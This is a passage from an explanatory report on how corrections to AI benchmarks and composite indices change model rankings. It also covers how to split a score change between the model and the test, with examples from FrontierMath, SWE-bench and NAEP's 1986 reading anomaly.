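| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |

Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, trailed ChatGPT by three tasks on the original tests. On the stricter tests, it lost nine fewer tasks than ChatGPT did and finished six ahead. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, also open, went from a tie with ChatGPT to a lead of two tasks. Liu and colleagues presented both results as evidence that weak tests can produce wrong rankings.

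These scores come from one answer per task. The study also reports results from repeated sampling, where the added tests did not reverse the ranking of either pair. Phind-CodeLlama already led ChatGPT on the original tests, 71.6% to 69.4%, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama trailed ChatGPT on both sets. The comparison is not quite even, since ChatGPT ran at one temperature while the open models were scored on their best result from four. Still, the study's best-known reversals depend on the sampling method.

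Across all 26 models, 5 of the 325 pairs (1.5%) reversed order in the single-answer results. Phind-CodeLlama overtook WizardCoder-CodeLlama as well as ChatGPT. The other three reversals were between models that all scored below 16%.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar change to two versions of SWE-bench, the 300-task Lite and the 500-task Verified. GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases in which an agent's code and the reference solution behaved differently. One original test for a curve-fitting function covered data with values missing from both inputs, but not from only one. An agent's solution passed this test but crashed on the added one. The researchers also fixed the code that reads results from the test log, which had misread test names when an entry ran over two lines.

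Together, the changes turned 176 passes into failures on Lite and 169 on Verified. Yu and colleagues report that 18 of 44 agents changed rank on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent had led devlo 55.0% to 54.2%, but it lost seven tasks and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

In the published scores, only 8 of 946 pairs reversed on Lite and 2 of 990 on Verified. Most of the other rank changes came from ties that formed or broke. All eight reversed pairs on Lite had been one to four tasks apart. Lite had 65 such pairs, so about 12% of them reversed. For example, OpenHands 1.8 had been one task ahead of Aider but fell behind when it lost seven tasks and Aider lost three.

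These corrections could only lower scores. OpenAI's later audit found tests in Verified that reject correct solutions, and fixing those tests would raise scores, perhaps by different amounts for different agents. The method also works only on tasks that at least one agent has solved.

### Rescoring 3,751 models on mathematics

The Open LLM Leaderboard included 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of school and university-level maths questions. Five solved examples in the prompt showed models how to end their replies: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models gave right answers in another form and got no credit. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked why an instruction-tuned Qwen model did so much worse at maths than its base version. The leaderboard's staff replied that such models did not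 follow the examples' format.

In February 2025, the maintainers of the Open LLM Leaderboard replaced its math grader with Math-Verify and rescored every submitted model. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes three kinds of fault in the old grader. It missed answers that lacked the expected sentence, could not convert some expressions, such as intervals and matrices, and rejected equivalent forms, such as 0.333333 for 1/3.

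With the new grader, the average model had 61 more problems marked correct, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer in a LaTeX box that the old grader could not parse. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the maths ranking, and Qwen derivatives took nearly all the places below them.

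The overall leaderboard combined maths with other tests, which diluted the effect. Its top four did not change, but many models rose 200 places or more. A rise of that size need not take a large gain in score. If 3,751 overall scores were spread evenly over 50 points, there would be 75 models per point, and a model could pass 200 others by gaining 2.7 points if their scores stayed the same. Hugging Face did not publish the share of model pairs whose order reversed.

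Outsiders could not easily check the new ranking. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran a small AceMath model with the latest public version of the harness and could not reach the posted result. The public version may not yet have included the new grader.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines several tests into one number, usually a weighted average. If model m scores s₁ to s_k on k tests, and the weights w₁ to w_k add up to 1, then

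I(m) = w₁s₁(m) + w₂s₂(m) + … + w_k s_k(m)

Changing the weights on the tests can reverse the ranking of two models even if their scores stay the same. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 50 on science, and model B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 62.5. If coding counts for 40% and science for 60%, B leads by 63 to 62. A is ahead whenever the weight on coding exceeds 15/35, or about 43%. A model stays ahead under every weighting only if it scores higher on every test. Adding a test raises its weight from zero, and dropping one lowers its weight to zero, so either change can also reverse a ranking.

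The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis is a prominent example. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, replaced three of the index's ten tests. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 73 to 70 under version 3.0, according to Aigazine, but trailed it by 48 to 49 under version 4.0.

The table gives the weights for three later versions. These weights come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the announcement of version 4.3 and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Some tests also changed to new editions but kept the same name.

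| Test | 4.1 (June 2026) | 4.3 (September 2026) | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 20% | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14% | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | – |
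| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6% | – | – |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% | – |
| CritPt (research physics) | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | 15% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf (questions on PDF files) | – | 10% | 5% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | – | 5% | 5% |
| FrontierCode (changes to software projects) | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific tasks) | – | – | 15% |

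Four tests in the June index keep their names in version 5.0, but all four have changed edition, so the two versions have no identical component.

The way an index converts results to a common scale also affects how much each test counts. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that version 5.0 turns AA-Briefcase's Elo rating, a score from head-to-head comparisons, into a fraction with (Elo − 500)/2000. Because the test has a published weight of 15%, a 100-point Elo lead adds 5 points to the test score and 0.75 to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double both effects without changing the published weight.

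### The September 2026 revision

On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped GPQA Diamond and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Version 4.3 followed within days. The day before version 4.2 came out, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 and ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later Astra was second, according to the ZDNet Korea interview *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* (장, 2026). Under version 4.3, Astra led Muse Spark by 53 to 48.

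The published scores meet the reversal condition. Claude Opus 5 fell 12 points, from 63 in August to 51 under version 4.3, while Astra fell 8, from 61 to 53. The revisions therefore favoured Astra by 4 points, which was enough to turn its 2-point deficit into a 2-point lead.

The new mix of benchmarks favored Astra, which, according to Artificial Analysis, led on GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA and the new edition of Terminal-Bench. Astra did worse than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, whose weight had halved. Version 4.2 also corrected answer keys in AA-LCR, adjusted the Elo scale for GDPval-AA and stopped SciCode from failing slow but correct programs. The published totals do not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of reweighting.

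When a revision comes one day after a surprising result, readers may suspect that the result prompted it. Artificial Analysis says it had been planning the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. Setting revision dates in advance would make such explanations easier to believe.

Artificial Analysis's August update had much less effect. The firm replaced the LLM judges on three tests and moved to a new edition of τ³-Banking. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, the largest rise was 2.7 points, and the firm describes the rankings as "largely consistent". Small changes in the index can still reflect larger changes in its components. The updated tests carried 44% of the weight, so a 2.7-point rise in the index means an average rise of about 6 points on those tests.

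### The Korean elimination

South Korea's government runs a competition to develop a national AI model. SemiAnalysis describes it as a tournament that evaluates teams every six months and gives the losers' resources to the winners. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced from the second stage in August 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* reports that Motif Technologies was eliminated despite having the highest Intelligence Index score of the competing teams.

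Motif filed an objection and asked the government to explain how the team with the best benchmark score could have the lowest overall score, according to Money Today (2026). This can happen because the overall score also included expert and user evaluations, on which Motif did worse. The benchmark result doesn't show whether the government chose sensible weights.

The dispute drew attention to companies that train models to do well on particular public tests. When Artificial Analysis increased its use of private tests less than three weeks later, some readers suspected a connection. George Cameron, the firm's co-founder, said in the interview with 장 that the revision was not a response to any particular event, that the share of private tests had been growing for some time, and that the firm applies the same method to every model. The revision came too late to have affected Motif's elimination,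 and no published evidence shows that the elimination influenced the revision.

### How often rankings reverse

The table lists the cases from this and earlier sections. Where no study published a count, the figures come from the published scores. Ties do not count as reversals.

| What changed | Models | Pairs reversed | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench: scaffold | 4 | 4 of 6 (67%) | −0.33 |
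| Arena-Hard: Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 10 | about 13 of 45 (29%) | 0.42 |
| MMLU in 2023: original or EleutherAI program | 6 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 0.47 |
| Omni-MATH-2: judge | 5 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.60 |
| HAL's tau-bench Airline: ungraded episodes graded | 6 | 2 of 15 (13%) | 0.64 |
| Arena-Hard: Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6 as judge | 10 | about 5 of 45 (11%) | 0.78 |
| Tau2-bench banking: grading code | 17 | 4 of 136 (3%) | 0.94 |
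| HumanEval: added tests | 26 | 5 of 325 (1.5%) | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench Lite: added tests and log reader | 44 | 8 of 946 (0.8%) | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified: added tests and log reader | 45 | 2 of 990 (0.2%) | 0.99 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard: maths grader | 3,751 | no count; top four unchanged, some models up 200 places | – |
| Intelligence Index: September revisions | – | at least 2 pairs near the top | – |
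| Intelligence Index: August judges | – | no count; order "largely consistent" | – |
| FrontierMath: version 2 | – | no count; similar order | – |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Large leaderboards include many pairs that no plausible correction could reverse, such as GPT-4 and a model that solves 2% of HumanEval, and these pairs lower the share of reversals. Four models form only six pairs, so one reversal is 17%. Chance may also account for some of the CORE-Bench reversals.

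Published cases probably exaggerate how often rankings reverse. Researchers have less reason to write a paper when a correction leaves the ranking unchanged, and audits tend to start where a ranking already looks wrong, as with LLaMA on MMLU and Qwen on maths. When the order holds, maintainers often say so in a sentence and publish no count of reversed pairs, as with FrontierMath and the August update to the Intelligence Index. Those statements are hard to check, and maintainers have an interest in making a revision sound harmless. Leaderboard maintainers could correct the bias and make their claims easier to check by publishing the number of reversed pairs with every new version.

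## Dividing a score change between the model and the test

Suppose a new model scores 74 on a benchmark where last year's model scored 50, and the maintainers revised the benchmark in between. Some of the 24 points may come from the revision. To find out how many, evaluators need to score both models on both versions of the test.

### The two-by-two design

The other two scores in this invented example are 56 and 62.

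| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 62 |
| New model | 56 | 74 |

On the old test, the new model is 6 points better, which is the capability change. The revision adds 12 points to the old model's score, which is the instrument effect. These add up to 18, and the remaining 6 points are the *interaction*, the extra amount that the revision adds to the new model's score. In the notation used so far, with m₁ and t₁ for the old model and test and m₂ and t₂ for the new ones,

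interaction = [S(m₂, t₂) − S(m₂, t₁)] − [S(m₁, t₂) − S(m₁, t₁)]

In the example, this is (74 − 56) − (62 − 50) = 6, so the total of 24 splits into 6 + 12 + 6.

An interaction can appear even when the new test doesn't favour the new model. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and no model matches a wrong key. Two models with true accuracies of 60% and 90% will then score 48% and 72%. Correcting the keys adds 12 points to the weaker model's score and 18 to the stronger model's. That is an interaction of 6 points, although the wrong keys had lowered both scores by a fifth.

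### Order of comparison and the Shapley average

Replacing the model first and the test second attributes 6 points to the model and 18 to the test. Replacing the test first attributes 12 points to each. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because each assigns the whole interaction to the change made second.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this in a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. The method takes every possible order of adding the contributors and averages what each one adds. The model's share here is (6 + 12)/2 = 9 points and the test's is (18 + 12)/2 = 15. With two factors, this splits the interaction equally between them.

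The average gives shares that add up to the total, but 9 points is not the new model's lead on either test. The GPT-4 coding results from 2023 show how misleading the average can be. Between March and June, GPT-4's score fell by 42 points when graders left the extra text in its output and rose by 18 when they removed it. June's score without the text was also 18 points higher than March's score with it. The model's Shapley share of that 18-point gain is (−42 + 18)/2 = −12 points, and the test's is +30. A reader who saw only the −12 would conclude that GPT-4 had become somewhat worse at coding, which matches neither result. Evaluators who can calculate a Shapley average already have all four scores, so they should publish those too.

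### Filling the cells

The old model's score on the old test and the new model's score on the new test usually exist already. The work needed to get the other two scores, the old model on the new test and the new model on the old test, depends on which part of the test changed.

| What changed | Old model on new test | New model on old test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, rubric or grading code | Re-grade saved answers | Re-grade its answers under the old version |
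| LLM judge | Re-grade saved answers with the new judge | Re-grade its answers with the old judge |
| Task text, prompt, scaffold or limits | Re-run the old model | Run the new model on the old version |
| Items removed | Average the saved marks on the remaining items | Run the new model on the removed items |

Evaluators can still score a retired model on the new test if they saved its answers and only the grading changed. If the task text or scaffold changed, they can't. If the old test's judge has been retired, they can't score the new model on the old test, even if they have all its answers.

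Three cells are enough to divide the change in one of the two orders. If the 56 in the example were missing, evaluators would still know that the revision added 12 points for the old model and that the new model leads by 12 on the new test. They would not know the new model's lead on the old test, or the interaction. If the 62 were missing too, they would know only the total change.

Sometimes the missing cell would be easy to fill. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 53.3% for Astra and 47.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the main part of the coding benchmark FrontierCode. According to a footnote, Astra ran with an added instruction to avoid excessive test files and write clean, mergeable code. OpenAI says it did not optimise the instruction for the benchmark, but running Sol with the same instruction would show how much of the 5.8-point gain depended on it.

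When a cell is too demanding to run in full, a random sample of items can estimate its score. When a hosting company's service kept failing, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 randomly chosen FrontierMath problems and retried each one until it finished. At a score of 50%, 100 items give a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the full 290.

### More than two factors

If k things may have changed, including the model, a complete design has 2ᵏ cells. Suppose a benchmark's maintainers change the scaffold, the task text, the answer key and the judge, and evaluators want to compare two models. That makes five factors and 32 scores. But only the model, scaffold and task text affect what the model writes, so evaluators need 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets of runs. They can then grade each set four times, once with each combination of answer key and judge.

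Changing one factor at a time needs fewer scores, only six for five factors, but it gives the result for just one of 120 possible orders. Claude Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench was split this way, with 36 points attributed to the scaffold and 17 to the corrected grading. Correcting the grading before changing the scaffold could give a different split.

Score changes in composite indices are easier to divide. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. GPT-6 Astra scored 57, up from 53 on version 4.3. Each test contributes its weight times its score, so subtracting the old contributions from the new ones divides Astra's 4-point gain among the tests without further runs. Treating the eight changes as separate factors would instead require 256 versions of the index.

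Evaluators can also use regression, which estimates the effects of several factors together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) present statistical models that estimate how difficult each benchmark item is and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. NIST illustrates the approach with 22 AI models on three benchmarks.

A regression can predict a missing cell only by assuming something about the interaction. One common assumption is that each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)). Under this assumption, the three scores of 50, 56 and 62 predict about 67 for the new model on the new test, whereas the actual score in the example is 74.

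### Counting gained and lost items

When two scores cover the same items, evaluators can compare them item by item. Let b be the number of items that went from wrong to right, c the number that went from right to wrong, and n the number of items in the benchmark. The change in the score and its standard error are

change = (b − c) / n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

Items with the same mark both times add nothing to the change in score, so this *paired* standard error is smaller when the two sets of marks mostly agree. Suppose the score on 200 items rises from 70% to 77%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the change is 4.4 points, so the 7-point rise could be chance. The paired standard error depends on how many items changed marks.

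| Gained (b) | Lost (c) | Change | Standard error | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 7 points | 1.8 points | 14.0 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 points | 2.5 points | 7.5 |
| 45 | 31 | 7 points | 4.3 points | 2.6 |

The last column is from a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If nothing but chance separates the two sets of marks, an item that changed is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic is

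(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the first two rows are significant and the third is not. When fewer than about 25 items changed, the exact coin-toss probability is more reliable.

The calculation works for two models on one test or one model on two tests. If evaluators re-grade saved answers with fixed code, the change on those items is exact, and the standard error matters only for generalizing to similar items. To find the standard error of the interaction, evaluators subtract the old model's change in marks from the new model's on each shared item, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by √n.

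### Item-level changes behind small gains

A small change in the average can hide large changes on individual items. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this in two pairs of small open models. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3.

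Cacioli adapted a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. It divides the change in a model's accuracy on a question by the standard error of that change, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Between the two Qwen models, accuracy reliably rose on 306 questions and reliably fell on 254. These changes largely cancelled out, leaving a gain of 2.8 points. McNemar's formula gives 4.8 for these counts, so the net improvement is only just significant even though accuracy reliably changed on 560 questions.

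The method uses one standard error for all questions in a pair, which makes it too lenient for questions of middling difficulty. For Qwen, it counts a change of two attempts out of ten as reliable. But if a model's true accuracy on a question is 50%, two sets of ten attempts will differ by at least two about half the time. Chance still cannot explain most of the Qwen result, because the median reliable change was nine attempts out of ten. The evidence for Llama is weaker because the median change was five out of ten, and the study gives conflicting totals for the number of changed questions, 426 and 591.

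The losses were also concentrated in certain subjects. Qwen 3 lost more questions than it gained in law, and Llama 3.1 did the same in physics, although each improved in the other three subjects. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average might get worse results.

Most evaluations collect only one answer per question, which makes item-level comparisons unreliable. For the Llama pair, single answers at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 questions that the repeated attempts classified as changed. They also showed changes on 329 questions, 83 of which had not reliably changed. Cacioli estimates that three attempts per question are enough for good reliability. The study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may answer more consistently.

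### FrontierMath before and after the correction

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, between two generations of models. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (37.5%) on version 1. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on version 2, or 40 of its 41 private problems. The scores are 60 points apart, but they come from different versions of the test.

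The missing cell is Astra's score on version 1. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reproduces Epoch's version 1 results for Tiers 1–3, last updated on 11 June, the day before version 2 came out. It includes neither Astra nor Claude Fable 5, another recent model. Epoch reports that the older models all score higher on version 2, so the correction raised their scores.

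The numbers of corrected and removed problems limit how large the effects could be. Epoch AI reports that version 2 of Tier 4 corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Up to two of the corrected problems may be public, so between 29 and 31 private problems stayed the same. The calculation of these effects assumes that no model gave the expected answer to a faulty problem and that each model would repeat its results on the unchanged problems.

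All 18 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved would then be among the unchanged ones. On version 2 it would solve those 18 and from none to all 12 of the corrected problems. Astra failed only one problem on version 2, so it would have solved between 28 and 31 of the 48 on version 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 37.5% | 44% to 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% to 65% | 97.6% |

Astra's lead is between 21 and 27 points on version 1 and between 24 and 54 on version 2. Under the Shapley average, the model accounts for 23 to 40 of the 60 points and the correction for 20 to 37. The interaction could be from about 1 to 33 points. If GPT-5.4 Pro guessed the intended meaning of some ambiguous problems, the ranges would be wider.

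An exact score for GPT-5.4 Pro on version 2 would remove most of this uncertainty. To fill the Astra cell, evaluators would need to check at most 19 problems (12 corrected and 7 removed). Where only the answer key changed, they could re-grade Astra's saved answer under the old key. For the rest, they would need to run Astra on the original text.

The evaluation setup may also account for some of the 60 points. Epoch ran its own evaluation of GPT-5.4 Pro, while OpenAI evaluates its models in its research environment or through its public interface and reports each model's best score across effort settings.

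Comparisons between the later models avoid the version problem, because OpenAI's table uses version 2 for all of them and Epoch AI had listed no further changes to that version as of 17 November.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (version 2) | Problems solved, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | about 34 |
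| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

Forty-one problems are too few to separate the top models with confidence. If the scores come from single runs, Astra either solved four problems that Fable 5 missed and missed none that Fable 5 solved, or solved five and missed one. If the two models were equally able, the exact version of McNemar's test gives results at least that uneven a probability of 12.5% in the first case and 22% in the second, so the 10-point gap could be chance. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is significant either way, with a probability below 1%.

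### Todd's FrontierMath forecast

The correction also affects how people judge forecasts. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the forecasting panel LEAP in August 2025 and made formal predictions for it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 with the 94% that AI had reached by September. He also gives a score of 40% at the end of 2025. He labels all three figures only as FrontierMath, but the version and tiers can be tentatively inferred from the arithmetic.

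| Figure | Likely version and tiers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, forecast for end of 2026 | Version 1, probably Tiers 1–3 | Todd compares it with the 40% below |
| 40%, end of 2025 | Version 1, Tiers 1–3 | The best score was 40.7%, or 118 of 290 problems; no whole number of Tier 4's 48 gives that |
| 94%, September 2026 | Version 2, probably Tiers 1–3 | 268 of 285 problems is 94%; no whole number of Tier 4's 41 gives that |

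The 94% score is very unlikely to come from version 1. At most 172 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 stayed the same in version 2, so a model scoring 94% on version 1 would have had to give the expected answer to about 100 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed.

The forecast missed by 62 points. We can estimate how much of that error the correction could explain with the same two-by-two table, using the forecast in place of the old model. If no model ever gives the expected answer to a faulty problem, and repaired problems are as hard as the others, then a version 1 score is 57% of the version 2 score, because 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty.

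| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's forecast | 32% | 56% |
| Best model by September 2026 | 54% | 94% |

On version 1, the best model beats the forecast by 22 points. Converting the forecast to version 2 adds 24 points and the interaction adds 16, for a total miss of 62. The correction accounts for between 24 and 40 of those points, depending on the order, with a Shapley average of 32. About half of the miss could therefore be due to the correction.

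The estimate depends heavily on how often models gave the expected answer to faulty problems. If the best model did so for a quarter of them, it would have scored 65% on version 1, and the correction would add 29 points to its score instead of 40.

Todd's forecast was too low even without the correction. The best version 1 score in 2025 was 40.7%, almost 9 points above his forecast for a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 in another survey was 40%, almost exactly right. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on version 1. So if Todd's forecast was for Tiers 1–3, models had beaten it by about 18 points on that version.

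Version 1 had little room to show further progress. A perfect model that never matched a wrong answer key would have scored about 57%, only 7 points above GPT-5.4 Pro. Todd also forecast 97% for 2030, and describes the 94% as arriving more than three years early. That forecast could hardly have come true on version 1, so its success depended on someone correcting the benchmark.

### Records that make attribution possible

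Much of the uncertainty in these estimates comes from missing records. Evaluators who keep the following can divide most later changes in a score.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Complete prompts and replies | Re-grading under a new key, rubric or judge |
| Exact model version, effort setting and hosting company | Re-running the same model under the same conditions |
| Versions of the items, key, rubric, harness and judge | Rebuilding the old test |
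| The mark for each item and each attempt | Counting gains and losses, and rescoring after items are gone |
| Failed requests and the marks they received | Separating hosting faults from wrong answers |

The model version has to be exact. Our World in Data lists the FrontierMath results of several Anthropic models as "Claude Opus 4", dated May, August and November 2025. The August and November entries are Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, but readers can distinguish them only by date. Another five entries under the same name have no date.

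Reports should also give the number of attempts behind a score. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% on Tier 4 doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems, since 34 out of 41 would round to 82.9%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, which would make the score less noisy than one from a single run.

Failed requests can lower a score by a few points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on version 1 of Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI gave it zero on 10 of the 290 problems because requests still failed after at least ten retries. Without those failures, it could have scored up to about 41%. Because Epoch published the count, readers can tell that up to 3 points of a later gain might come from fewer failed requests rather than a better model.

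Maintainers of private benchmarks can publish each model's score on each problem without revealing the questions, by giving every problem an arbitrary number and noting which version of it each model received. For FrontierMath, readers could then see how many of the 18 problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved were unchanged in version 2. They could also compare old and new models directly on the unchanged problems.

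Official guidance on these practices is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST calls the practices preliminary, and adopting them is voluntary. The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, the international network, does not cover how to interpret results. It refers readers to other documents, including NIST's, for the additional problems of evaluating agents.

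## Linking scores across test versions with fixed reference items

To compare two models across two versions of a test, evaluators ideally score both models on both versions, but the older model may no longer be available. Educational testers always have this problem, because the nine-year-olds who took the test two years ago are now eleven. They link the versions with *anchors*, questions that stay the same in both. Evaluators of AI models have begun to use anchor questions too, along with anchor answers that a judge regrades periodically.

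### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that tests a national sample of pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Its 1986 results showed that reading scores had fallen steeply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and risen slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes the programme's director, Archie Lapointe, as saying that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Other reading tests showed no similar fall.

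The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, looked for a mistake that could explain the drop in scores. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. Changes to the test itself remained a possible explanation, but the existing data were not enough to measure how much they had lowered the scores.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a government review panel also blamed the test for the fall in scores. The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and asked more background questions, which may have hurt weaker pupils most. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed, arguing that the fall was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as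 a move away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

Both sides were arguing from plausibility, because no comparable groups of pupils had taken the two tests in the same year. In 1988 NAEP ran a *bridge study*, in which comparable samples of pupils took the 1984 and 1986 tests. The analysis appeared in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the analysis showed that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. This is consistent with a mild version of Chall's view, but most of the reported fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different order and under different time pressure in 1986.

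The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

### Changing a measure safely

Taken literally, that rule would forbid maintainers from fixing a faulty test. Leaving FrontierMath's faulty problems uncorrected, for example, would have kept old and new scores comparable but hidden most further progress.

Even an unchanged question can come to measure something else. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news more often and not because pupils had learned more science.

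After the anomaly, NAEP split into a main assessment, which changes with school curricula, and a long-term trend assessment, which keeps the same booklets and procedures. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP's policy, notes that the two trend lines do not quite match where they overlap. An unchanged test therefore still measures what it was designed to measure, which may differ from what schools now want to know.

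A less permanent arrangement is to run the old and new versions together for a while after each major revision, an idea that Kolen traces to Zwick, one of the researchers who investigated the anomaly. Maintainers have to pay for two tests and readers have to follow two sets of scores, but if the new version gives odd results, the old trend is still available. The 1990 report made a similar recommendation, that new questions should count towards long-term trends only after NAEP had used them in two consecutive assessments.

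One year of overlap may not be enough, because the gap between the versions could differ in other years. The gap can also differ between AI models when a correction raises a strong model's score more than a weak one's, so an overlap should include models of different strengths. An overlap is in one way easier to arrange for models than for pupils, because a model can take both versions without getting tired or remembering the first.

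### Linking through common items

If running every model on both versions would cost too much, evaluators can use a smaller set of shared questions. They can't directly compare average scores on the questions that aren't shared, because those questions may differ in difficulty. *GIM* (2026), which presents a benchmark of mixed reasoning tasks, points out that 70% on easy questions represents less ability than 70% on hard ones.

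*Item response theory*, developed for educational tests, separates a test taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes the difficulty. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. If a is 1, a model half a unit above the difficulty has a 62% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units above has an 88% chance.

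Researchers estimate these numbers from a table of right and wrong answers, a step called *calibration*. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every θ and every b changes nothing. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves all the probabilities the same. Two separate calibrations can therefore use different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a *link* converts one into the other:

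ability on old scale = A × ability on new scale + B

An unchanged anchor item should have the same difficulty in both versions once its difficulty is converted in the same way. Evaluators choose A and B so that the anchors' difficulties match as closely as possible. In the invented example below, A is 1, so B is the average difference between the anchors' old and new difficulties.

| Anchor | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | New scale, if item 4 has leaked |
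|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Without the leak, B is 0.5, so a new model with an ability of 1.2 on the new scale has an ability of 1.7 on the old scale. That is 0.7 above an old model at 1.0.

Suppose the fourth question has entered the new models' training data. The question becomes much easier for them, and its estimated difficulty drops by 2 units. The link counts this drop as a difference between the scales, so B rises to 1.0 and the new model's estimated ability becomes 2.2. One leaked question out of four has raised the apparent gain from 0.7 to 1.2.

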